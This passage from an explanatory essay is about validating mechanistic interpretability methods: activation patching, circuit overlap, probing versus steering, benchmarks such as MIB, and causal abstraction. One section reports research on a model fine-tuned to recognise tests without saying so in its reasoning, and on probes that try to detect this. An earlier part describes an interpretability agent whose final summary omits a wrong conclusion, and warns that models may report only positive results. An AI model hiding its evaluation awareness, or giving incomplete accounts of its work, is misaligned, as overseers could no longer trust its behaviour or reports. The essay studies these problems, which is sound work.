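Haklay and colleagues published parts of an agent's run on L9H9, one of the three name movers. The agent started well, finding that the head attended mainly to the person who was not giving and, using the logit lens, that the head's output strongly favoured that person's name. But in its final report, the agent concluded that the head encodes position rather than identity, because "patching doesn't transfer specific names".

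A correct patching result could easily lead to this conclusion. Suppose the agent runs the Mary and John sentence but replaces L9H9's output with that head's output from a sentence where the answer is "Alice". The probability of "Mary" falls from 0.60 to 0.48, and that of "Alice" rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026. "Alice" is now 26 times as probable, and the gap between its logit and that of "Mary" has shrunk by 3.5. But the other two name movers are still copying "Mary", so "Alice" remains very unlikely. The patching tool reports only the ten most probable tokens unless the agent asks for others, so "Alice" might not appear at all.

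Under the agent's instructions, a rise in the inserted name's probability means the head carries identity. The agent makes an error when it goes beyond them and concludes from the lack of a rise that the head carries position, instead of asking for Alice's logit or patching all three name movers together. The error could then spread, because the system groups components by their written descriptions without further experiments. L9H9 might be grouped with the S-inhibition heads, which do pass on position.

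Comparing the answer with the published circuit might not reveal the mistake. The agent's closing summary omits the claim about position and describes a head that promotes the recipient's name, so a judge reading only the summary would probably accept the head as a name mover.

To catch the error, a human would need both sentences, the exact patch, and the logits of "Mary", "John" and "Alice" before and after the patch. The record should also include what the agent predicted before the patch, which explanations it considered afterwards, and why it stopped testing. Haklay and colleagues published one round of the agent's plans and its final report, but not the patching results in between, so readers cannot tell whether the agent went wrong in this way. Mechanist saves its plans and results in files, but checking that a number came from a real experiment would not catch this error, because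 the agent drew a wrong inference from a correct number.

The record should also include failed runs and rejected hypotheses, since Barez and colleagues warn that models may report only positive results. They suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which the automated checks flagged. An agent that misreads a missing rise for one head is likely to do so for others, so even a small sample could reveal the repeated error if reviewers can see the logits.

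## When does agreement between methods count as evidence, and what does disagreement mean?

The agent that decided L9H9 carries position could have checked its conclusion with Wang and colleagues' copying test instead of another patch. That test does not alter a run of the model, so the other name movers cannot mask the result. Researchers call this triangulation, which means testing one claim with methods that would fail for different reasons.

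### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this idea precise for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They asked how to tell whether a test measures the trait it is named after. A score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method. Two questionnaires about honesty might agree because both measure honesty, or because some people tick "yes" to almost anything.

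Their solution was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other methods for measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less well with measures of other traits. In one dataset from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Their ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but the rating and the word test for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than four separate traits.

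Applying this to circuits requires a measure of how similar two circuits are. The usual one is the Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, there are twelve heads in total and the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67.

Suppose a researcher looks for a ten-head circuit in GPT-2 small for each of two tasks, choosing the right name and completing the year in which a war ended. She finds each circuit twice, once by patching and once by examining only the heads' weights. The table gives two made-up sets of results, with the number of shared heads followed by the overlap.

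| Comparison | Two distinct circuits | Mostly general-purpose heads |
|---|---|---|
| Names: patching and weights | 8 (0.67) | 8 (0.67) |
| Years: patching and weights | 7 (0.54) | 7 (0.54) |
| Patching: names and years | 3 (0.18) | 9 (0.82) |
| Weights: names and years | 2 (0.11) | 8 (0.67) |
| Different task and different method | 2 (0.11) | 7 (0.54) |

The two methods agree on each task equally well in both columns. In the left column they agree much less across tasks, which is evidence that each task has its own circuit. In the right column, both methods may be selecting heads that matter for almost any text. Comparing the results with chance would not reveal this, because two random sets of ten heads out of 144 share only 0.7 heads on average.

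Two tasks can use some of the same components, so high overlap between their circuits is not always a flaw. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the circuits for the names task and a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Comparing circuits across tasks is therefore most informative when the tasks should need different computations.

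The overlap also depends on the circuits' sizes. A three-head circuit that lies entirely inside a 26-head circuit has an overlap of only 0.12. Mechanistic Validity suggests treating values above 0.6 as strong agreement, but it illustrates this with a hypothetical example, and no fixed threshold would suit circuits of very different sizes.

### Why independence matters

Suppose a mechanistic claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and a test passes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. One pass therefore raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 80%:

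$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4, \qquad \frac{4}{4+1}=80\%$$

If the two tests always pass or fail together, the second leaves the probability at 50%. If the second test repeats the first one's result half the time and is otherwise independent, two passes raise the probability to 60%.

Tests are independent here if their errors are unrelated. Two good tests will often agree because both are right, and they can still be independent. If one independent test passes and the other fails, the results cancel out and the probability of the claim returns to 20%.

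Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, contrasted independent routes to one conclusion with a chain of steps that must all be right. Studies that combine methods often rely on such a chain. In the Mary and John study, path patching, attention patterns and the copying test each supported a different conclusion about the heads. If three such conclusions each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all three would be right 73% of the time. Using another method to explain a further part makes an account more complete, but it doesn't make the existing parts more certain. If each part instead had two independent lines of evidence, each sound 90% of the time, all three parts would have at least one sound line 97% of the time.

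Wimsatt also described how agreement can mislead. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as individuals. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. When Michael Wade tested it in flour beetles, it had a strong effect. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions behind the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, so any two models shared at least one.

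Interpretability methods can share assumptions too.

| Pair of methods | Shared assumption | How both could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation and resampling | The rest of the model does not compensate | Backup heads hide an important head both times |
| Attribution patching with and without the curvature correction | Slopes near the original activation predict a large change | Both underestimate a head that feeds into saturated attention |
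| Linear probe and difference between averages | The labelled groups differ only in the property of interest | Both find a direction for something else that differs |
| Attribution graph and feature ablation | The feature dictionary contains what matters | Both miss computation hidden in the error terms |
| Patching and reading a head's weights | A single head is the right unit | Both miss a role spread across several heads |

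The last pair has the least in common, because one method changes a run of the model and the other doesn't require running it. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. They described agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. If mean ablation and resampling give the same result, that mainly shows the result is repeatable.

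Methods that differ in principle can still depend on the same data or on each other's output. If every test of the names circuit uses the same 15 templates, an oddity in the templates can affect them all. Munigety trained an autoencoder at the location that patching had ranked highest, so finding name features there could not independently confirm that choice.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

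Low overlap between two circuits does not necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D. To vary the inputs without changing the task, they took the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC, the automatic method that deletes unimportant connections, on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

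| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an overlap of only 0.366, but two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Most of the difference therefore comes from repeating the search, and the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. The researchers could see this only because they had run the search several times per band.

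On average, the circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. The one exception was in the largest model, where circuits found on common words had an accuracy of 72% on rarer words, compared with 92% for circuits found on rarer words and tested on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

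Two circuits can work on the same inputs without sharing a mechanism. The clock and pizza networks both added correctly, and a model with backup heads could contain two circuits that each produce the right answer. The circuits here also had a core in common, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. Heads that copy by induction were concentrated among the connections found in every condition.

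Another of the study's results is harder to interpret. In the largest model, adding connections described as specific to one band to the core (the connections found in every condition) raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others. The 0.756 gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added connections probably included some shared by several bands, which would likely help on those bands too.

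Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue. The tests separated the circuits for the two rules. The main result still covers mostly one simple task in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it does not rule out differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component.

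The study also compared ACDC with EAP-IG, which ranks connections by their gradients. Circuits of the same size from the two methods had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. But in the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits were right at most 15% of the time, while ACDC's were right at least 88% of the time. The disagreement there mainly reflects the EAP-IG circuits' failure at the task, so it helps to check accuracy before interpreting an overlap.

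The accuracy check has to use only the connections that the method selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from any component in the core raised its accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had criticised the original test of the names circuit for a similar reason.

### A probe succeeds but steering fails

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs. Suppose a probe detects a property accurately, but steering with the probe's direction does not change the model's behaviour. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two experiments measure different things, so both results can be correct. The model may not use the information, but there are other explanations to test first.

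The probe's direction may work well for reading the property but poorly for changing it. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, where the first is the property plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing the property moves the activation only along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction also changes the second coordinate, which later layers may use for something else.

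Steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations, (1, 0) here, would test this explanation. In every model tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the best steering direction was closer to this difference than the best probing direction was.

Whether a direction works can also depend on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much steering raises the total probability $P_c$ of the words that express a concept. For a small push along a direction *v*, they wrote the change as a product of three factors:

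$$\Delta P_c \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The vector *Jv* lists how much the push changes each token's logit, and $r_c$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Each token counts toward the standard deviations σ and the correlation in proportion to its current probability *p*. Capacity is therefore small if the push hardly affects the output, and alignment is negative if the push favours tokens that don't express the concept.

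Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P_c(1-P_c)}$, where $P_c$ is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when $P_c$ is 50% but only 0.01 when $P_c$ is 0.01%, so the same push has one-fiftieth of the effect if the other factors are unchanged. A researcher should therefore try steering on texts where the concept is already a plausible continuation.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When they restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. This suggests that some of the failures came from the choice of direction, although they measured success by the probability of particular words rather than by a model's wider behaviour.

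Steering may also have no visible effect because it is too weak or because its effects cancel out across examples. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the true answer perfectly, but steering had no consistent effect at four small strengths, the largest of which was 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. Steering every example in the same direction could help some and harm others, so the study also included a test in which the sign depended on the true answer. For one of the two possible answers, neither sign had any effect at these strengths. This rules out cancellation for that answer, but stronger steering might still have an effect.

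A direction may also carry other information that the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that 88% of a signal for one kind of failure on medical questions overlapped with computation needed for the task. Erasing that signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Researchers can detect this problem by checking whether steering harms answers that were already correct.

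Some properties may be impossible to steer in the intended way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a steering direction from signals that predict whether an answer will be correct. None consistently improved the answers, although the tests were small. One possible reason is that the probe detected how hard a question was, in which case making the activation look like one from an easy question would not supply the missing knowledge.

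### A head attends to a token but ablating it changes nothing

An attention head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy, so if a head has a large attention weight but ablating it has no effect, this may mean only that the head is irrelevant to this prediction. The table lists other explanations and ways to test them, using the Mary and John example.

| Possible explanation | Test |
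|---|---|
| The head copies almost nothing from the token | Measure the length of $W_{OV}x_s$, the vector it would write |
| Other heads compensate | Corrupt only the head's direct route to the logits, or ablate likely backups with it |
| The replacement was almost the same as the original | Compare the head's output before and after |
| The head affects both names equally | Check the logits of "Mary" and "John" separately |
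| The head matters only for other inputs | Repeat the ablation on sentences with different wording or name order |

For example, if a head adds 1.0 to the logits of both names, ablating it lowers both logits by 1.0 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The head makes the two names more probable than other words, but a researcher who measured only the difference would miss this.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A head might attend to Mary, copy her name and have a backup, while the replacement sentence also has "Mary" as its answer. The researcher would then need to both ablate the backup and change the replacement sentence to see the head's effect.

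### Tracing and editing point to different layers

Causal tracing and model editing both seem to show where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For tracing, they added noise to a subject such as "Paris", restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. For editing, they mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

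If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best for facts with a large tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

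ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance behind these percentages probably comes from the last layer's failures. That leaves little variation at the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

The methods may disagree because they test different things. Tracing tests which activations restore a true answer when noise is added to the subject, while editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a false answer from a normal prompt. To check this explanation, the researchers designed an editing task that used the noisy subject and required the true answer. Tracing predicted editing success better on this task, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor, so the mismatch explains only part of the disagreement.

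An edit might also override a fact without changing where the model stores it. The new weights could write a stronger signal for the false answer, or activate a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues suggested. A researcher could check whether the original fact's signal remains in the activations after the edit, and should also edit layers where tracing found no effect. Editing only layer 6 would have seemed to confirm the tracing results, because that layer was chosen from their average and ROME succeeded there 99% of the time.

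## How do the methods fare where the answer is known?

Nobody knows where GPT-J stores a fact, so when tracing and editing point to different layers, researchers can't tell which method is right. They can check a method only on a system whose workings are already known.

### A microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip fetches instructions, stores numbers in registers and adds them. Jonas and Kording worked on a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated it as an unknown organism with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

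First they disabled each transistor in turn. About 1,560 transistors made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some stopped only one game. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong belongs to something like an adder, which that game happened to need, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

They then measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although none has a direct role in setting it. Dimensionality reduction did better, since some of its components tracked the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But the researchers recognised these signals because they already knew the chip's design. They concluded that the methods found structure in the data without explaining how the chip processes information.

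Jonas and Kording had the full wiring diagram and the state of every transistor, so missing data can't explain this. The problem is that most of the analyses used a transistor, or a region of transistors, as the unit and a game as its function. Adding more methods with the same assumptions would not have exposed the mistake. Jonas and Kording did not propose a computation, such as "these transistors add two bits", and test its predictions, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. The result is therefore evidence against accumulating separate findings, but much weaker evidence against using one method to test what another suggests.

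### Networks with a built-in answer

For transformers, researchers can construct the answer themselves. Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. One such program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes $z_s = 1$ at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these values:

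$$A_{t,s} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\le t} z_s$$

For the text "a x b x", the head outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method that attributes the averaging to any other component is wrong.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, so a sparse autoencoder would have nothing to disentangle. Lindner and colleagues therefore also trained compressed versions, in which variables have to share dimensions.

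For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead assigned each step of a known program to a component and trained a transformer to meet three requirements. The transformer must give the right answers. Swapping in an assigned component's activation from another input must have the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. Swapping any other component must have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the third requirement rules out backup heads, so these networks can't be used to test how self-repair affects a method's results.

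### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for methods, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

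In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and patches the rest with activations from another input. If *m* is the logit difference, *N* the full model and ∅ the model with everything patched, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

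where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion *k* of the connections. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, and CMD measures how far they are from matching the model, so 0 is best. Suppose a random ranking achieves nothing until half the connections are in place and then rises steadily to 1. Its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75, which is close to what random rankings actually score.

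Nobody knows the correct circuits in these four models, so both scores measure only what a circuit does. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a network in the style of InterpBench that solves the Mary and John task with a known circuit. For this network they report AUROC, which measures how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the others.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD |
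|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

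(The last two columns are for the Mary and John task.)

Patching each connection separately had the best score on GPT-2 small and the worst on the known circuit, where it did worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for its uneven results. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening, did as well as one form of integrated gradients on the known circuit but barely beat a random ranking on Qwen.

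The ranking on the known circuit is thus a poor predictor of the ranking on ordinary models. Small differences in the first column mean little, since random scores averaged 0.44, not the expected 0.5. But the large reversals need another explanation. The artificial network may be unusual, or CMD may measure something other than whether a method finds the right connections. Any set of connections that reproduces the logit difference gets a good CMD, and a model can contain several such sets.

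### Finding a variable

In the second track, researchers propose a causal model of the task, and a method has to find where the network represents a variable from that causal model. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. The sum 17 + 75 carries a 1, while 23 + 34 does not. If a method has isolated the carry, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 92 to 82. A patch that transfers the whole answer would produce 57 instead. The score is the percentage of patches that give the predicted output.

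Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions, with several ready-made sets of units. For neurons, which here means the standard dimensions of an activation, and for principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask to select the units to patch. These are the averages over layers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Units patched | Carry in addition | Position of the answer, colour questions | Position of the answer, science questions | Answer letter, colour questions |
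|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 54% | 77% | 74% | 94% |
| Neurons | 47% | 66% | 69% | 86% |
| Principal components | 37% | 53% | 72% | 65% |
| SAE features | 38% | 58% | 55% | 80% |
| Whole activation | 35% | 46% | 47% | 77% |

SAE features did no better than neurons at any of these. DAS had an advantage because only it used the causal model to construct its directions. But the mask used the same supervision to choose among neurons as among SAE features, so the comparison between those two is fair. That comparison covers public SAEs and variables that researchers had already named. The benchmark doesn't test whether features help researchers discover which variables to look for, as they did in the line-breaking study.

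The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. The methods may have failed, or, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, these models may have no carry variable. The paths that Ameisen and colleagues traced for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku include no obvious carry. If Llama adds in a similar way, even a perfect method would score badly.

The benchmark also covered the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which pass on both the repeated name and its position. Assigning position to three of these heads and the name to the fourth, L8H10, predicted the logits better than any other division by whole heads. Using directions within the heads instead reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

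### Changes on the leaderboard

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching and two forms of integrated gradients. On the Mary and John task, the average reached a CPR of 2.11 in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best of the three alone. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen, it reached only 0.79, compared with 1.16 for the best of the three. All three methods rely on gradients, so averaging them can reduce noise but may not remove an error they share. Adding a fourth method, which learns a mask, raised CPR to 2.43 on the first task and 1.19 on the second.

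Another team kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign across resamples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, where lower is better, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, against 0.13 for one of the original methods. Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best.

One team entered the variable track, with two nonlinear extensions of DAS. Both raised the average score from 58% to 70% for separating a city's country from its continent and language in Llama. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables that aren't in the model, just as a probe can compute the answer itself. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but it scored 53% on the carry, no better than ordinary DAS.

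In September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place for circuits, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The method trains a ranking of components directly. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, partly patches the lower-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer.

An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. On average, a faithfulness curve with that mean is at least 4.6 away from the full model's value of 1. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. Such a circuit may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but it does not represent the model faithfully.

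Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. They also note that half of the CPR comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model, which makes it a poor measure of small circuits. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores highest and gives small circuits more weight.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing method, showed that the Matryoshka circuits overshoot on the Mary and John task. Its method did better on CMD in the benchmark's public test. The method patches sets of components while holding some later components at their normal values, so that the later ones can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the main ones (0.14). Holding later components in place reversed the order, with 0.60 for the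 backups and 1.16 for the main heads.

They also measure how much removing a circuit harms other tasks, and subtract that harm from the harm to the intended task. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of a model's performance on names and an average of 50% on other tasks, the circuit scores 0.4. This resembles Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity, which neither CPR nor CMD tests. But each new measure is introduced alongside a method that does well on it, so it would help if other teams compared the methods.

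### A model that marks tests

Researchers want to detect when a model recognises a test, because it can then behave differently. They usually look in the model's written reasoning, which may not mention the test. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test settings when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

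Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to add a marker symbol to its final response whenever it recognises a test, and to avoid discussing this in its reasoning. They then label each prompt by whether the marker appears.

How often the marker appears depends on whether the instructions describe the conversation as an evaluation. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of responses normally and in 94.3% when they did. When the instructions said the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tried. Without either statement, the model mostly marked exam-style questions. The marker appeared more often on prompts where the original model mentioned test-like questions, but not on those where it expressed suspicion that someone was testing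 its intentions. The marker is therefore a better label for the model's recognition of exam questions than of safety tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from activations earlier in the same response. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, and Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations. All of these came from the original model, before it had learned what the marker means. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for the best version of each, using activations from just before the model begins its reasoning.

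| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable across all four sets, and none could be distinguished from guessing on Triggers. These figures overstate the methods' performance because they are the best of many attempts. Most of the probes built from contrasting statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", had medians close to 0.5. An unmodified copy of the original model, given the same questions as the oracle, reached 0.580 with its best readout, so training the oracle added little.

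The BBH scores are also suspect. Each prompt in that set begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well by detecting the word. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

One of the contrasting directions could be used to control the marker but not to predict it. On WildChat, steering one way along it raised the marker rate from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. As a detector on the same conversations, it had an AUC of 0.477, which is about chance. This is the reverse of the previous section, where a probe could succeed when steering failed. The steering changed six layers, while the detector read one layer at one position, so the two experiments may have involved different parts of the computation.

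Donnelly and colleagues call this setting easy in several respects because the model relies on conspicuous cues and produces a visible marker. They caution that they studied one model with one training recipe, that the marker expresses the recognition, and that tasks involving tools fell outside what the model had learned. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would put methods built on the original model at a disadvantage. A probe trained on the markers might do better, but ordinary models don't produce such labels.

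### From artificial cases to ordinary models

How much a result carries over depends on what the artificial case leaves out. Success on a compiled network shows that a method can work when every variable has its own dimensions, which is rarely true of a trained model. In an InterpBench network, nothing compensates for a missing component, so success there shows only that the method can work under that condition. Neither result predicts how well the method will work on the name movers in GPT-2 and their backups.

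Patching each connection failed on the benchmark's known circuit but did well on GPT-2, so that failure alone would be a poor reason to abandon the method. Failure on an artificial case is more informative when that case is easier than the real one in every respect that matters to the method.

Results on different model organisms can also conflict. The sleeper-agent detector that Barez and colleagues describe was almost perfect, but those models had a fixed trigger, whereas Donnelly and colleagues' model classifies each prompt by its content. The first result alone would make a reader too optimistic about detecting when a model recognizes a test.

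Researchers are also starting to use known circuits as training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a network on labelled circuits from some models and tasks, then applies it to unseen ones. To do this, it extends InterpBench with eight cases based on compiled programs. The results are preliminary. The unseen cases in this benchmark are also artificial, so testing on them can't show whether the approach would find the circuit in a model that nobody has explained.

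## Can the methods be brought into one account?

In an InterpBench network, researchers know which component holds which variable because they built it that way. For an ordinary model, they have to propose the variables and test whether the model has them. Causal abstraction is the leading attempt to define what counts as passing that test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that the framework can serve as a common language for most of the field's methods.

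### Swapping a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Her hypothesis is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. She must also propose where the network represents *S*, such as in a few neurons in the second layer.

To test this, she runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at that location, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds *S*, the network adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6. This operation, called an interchange intervention, is the same as activation patching, but here the causal model predicts the exact answer, not just that the answer will change.

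One correct prediction is weak evidence. If the location held *b* + *c*, the network would add 11 to 1 and also answer 12. If it held *a* + *c*, the network would add 10 to 2 and get 12 again. The answers match because the two inputs differ by 3 in every position. With (4, 7, 9) in place of (4, 5, 6), the network would answer 14 if the location held *a* + *b*, 17 if it held *b* + *c*, 15 if it held *a* + *c*, and 20 if it held the final answer.

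Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[N(x_i;\, S \leftarrow x_i') = A(x_i;\, S \leftarrow x_i')\big]$$

Here *N* is the network's answer on input $x_i$ when *S* comes from $x_i'$, *A* is the causal model's answer after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged can therefore inflate the score. On a yes/no task, guessing scores 50%.

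IIA looks only at answers, while causal abstraction is stricter. It requires an alignment, which assigns a separate group of the network's internal values to each variable and translates those values into the variable's own. The researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same place:

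$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

$N_i$ is the network's complete state after intervention *i*, τ is the translation, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the causal model after the matching intervention. The causal model may leave out some of the network's values and represent different activations with the same value.

It is easy to simplify too far. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

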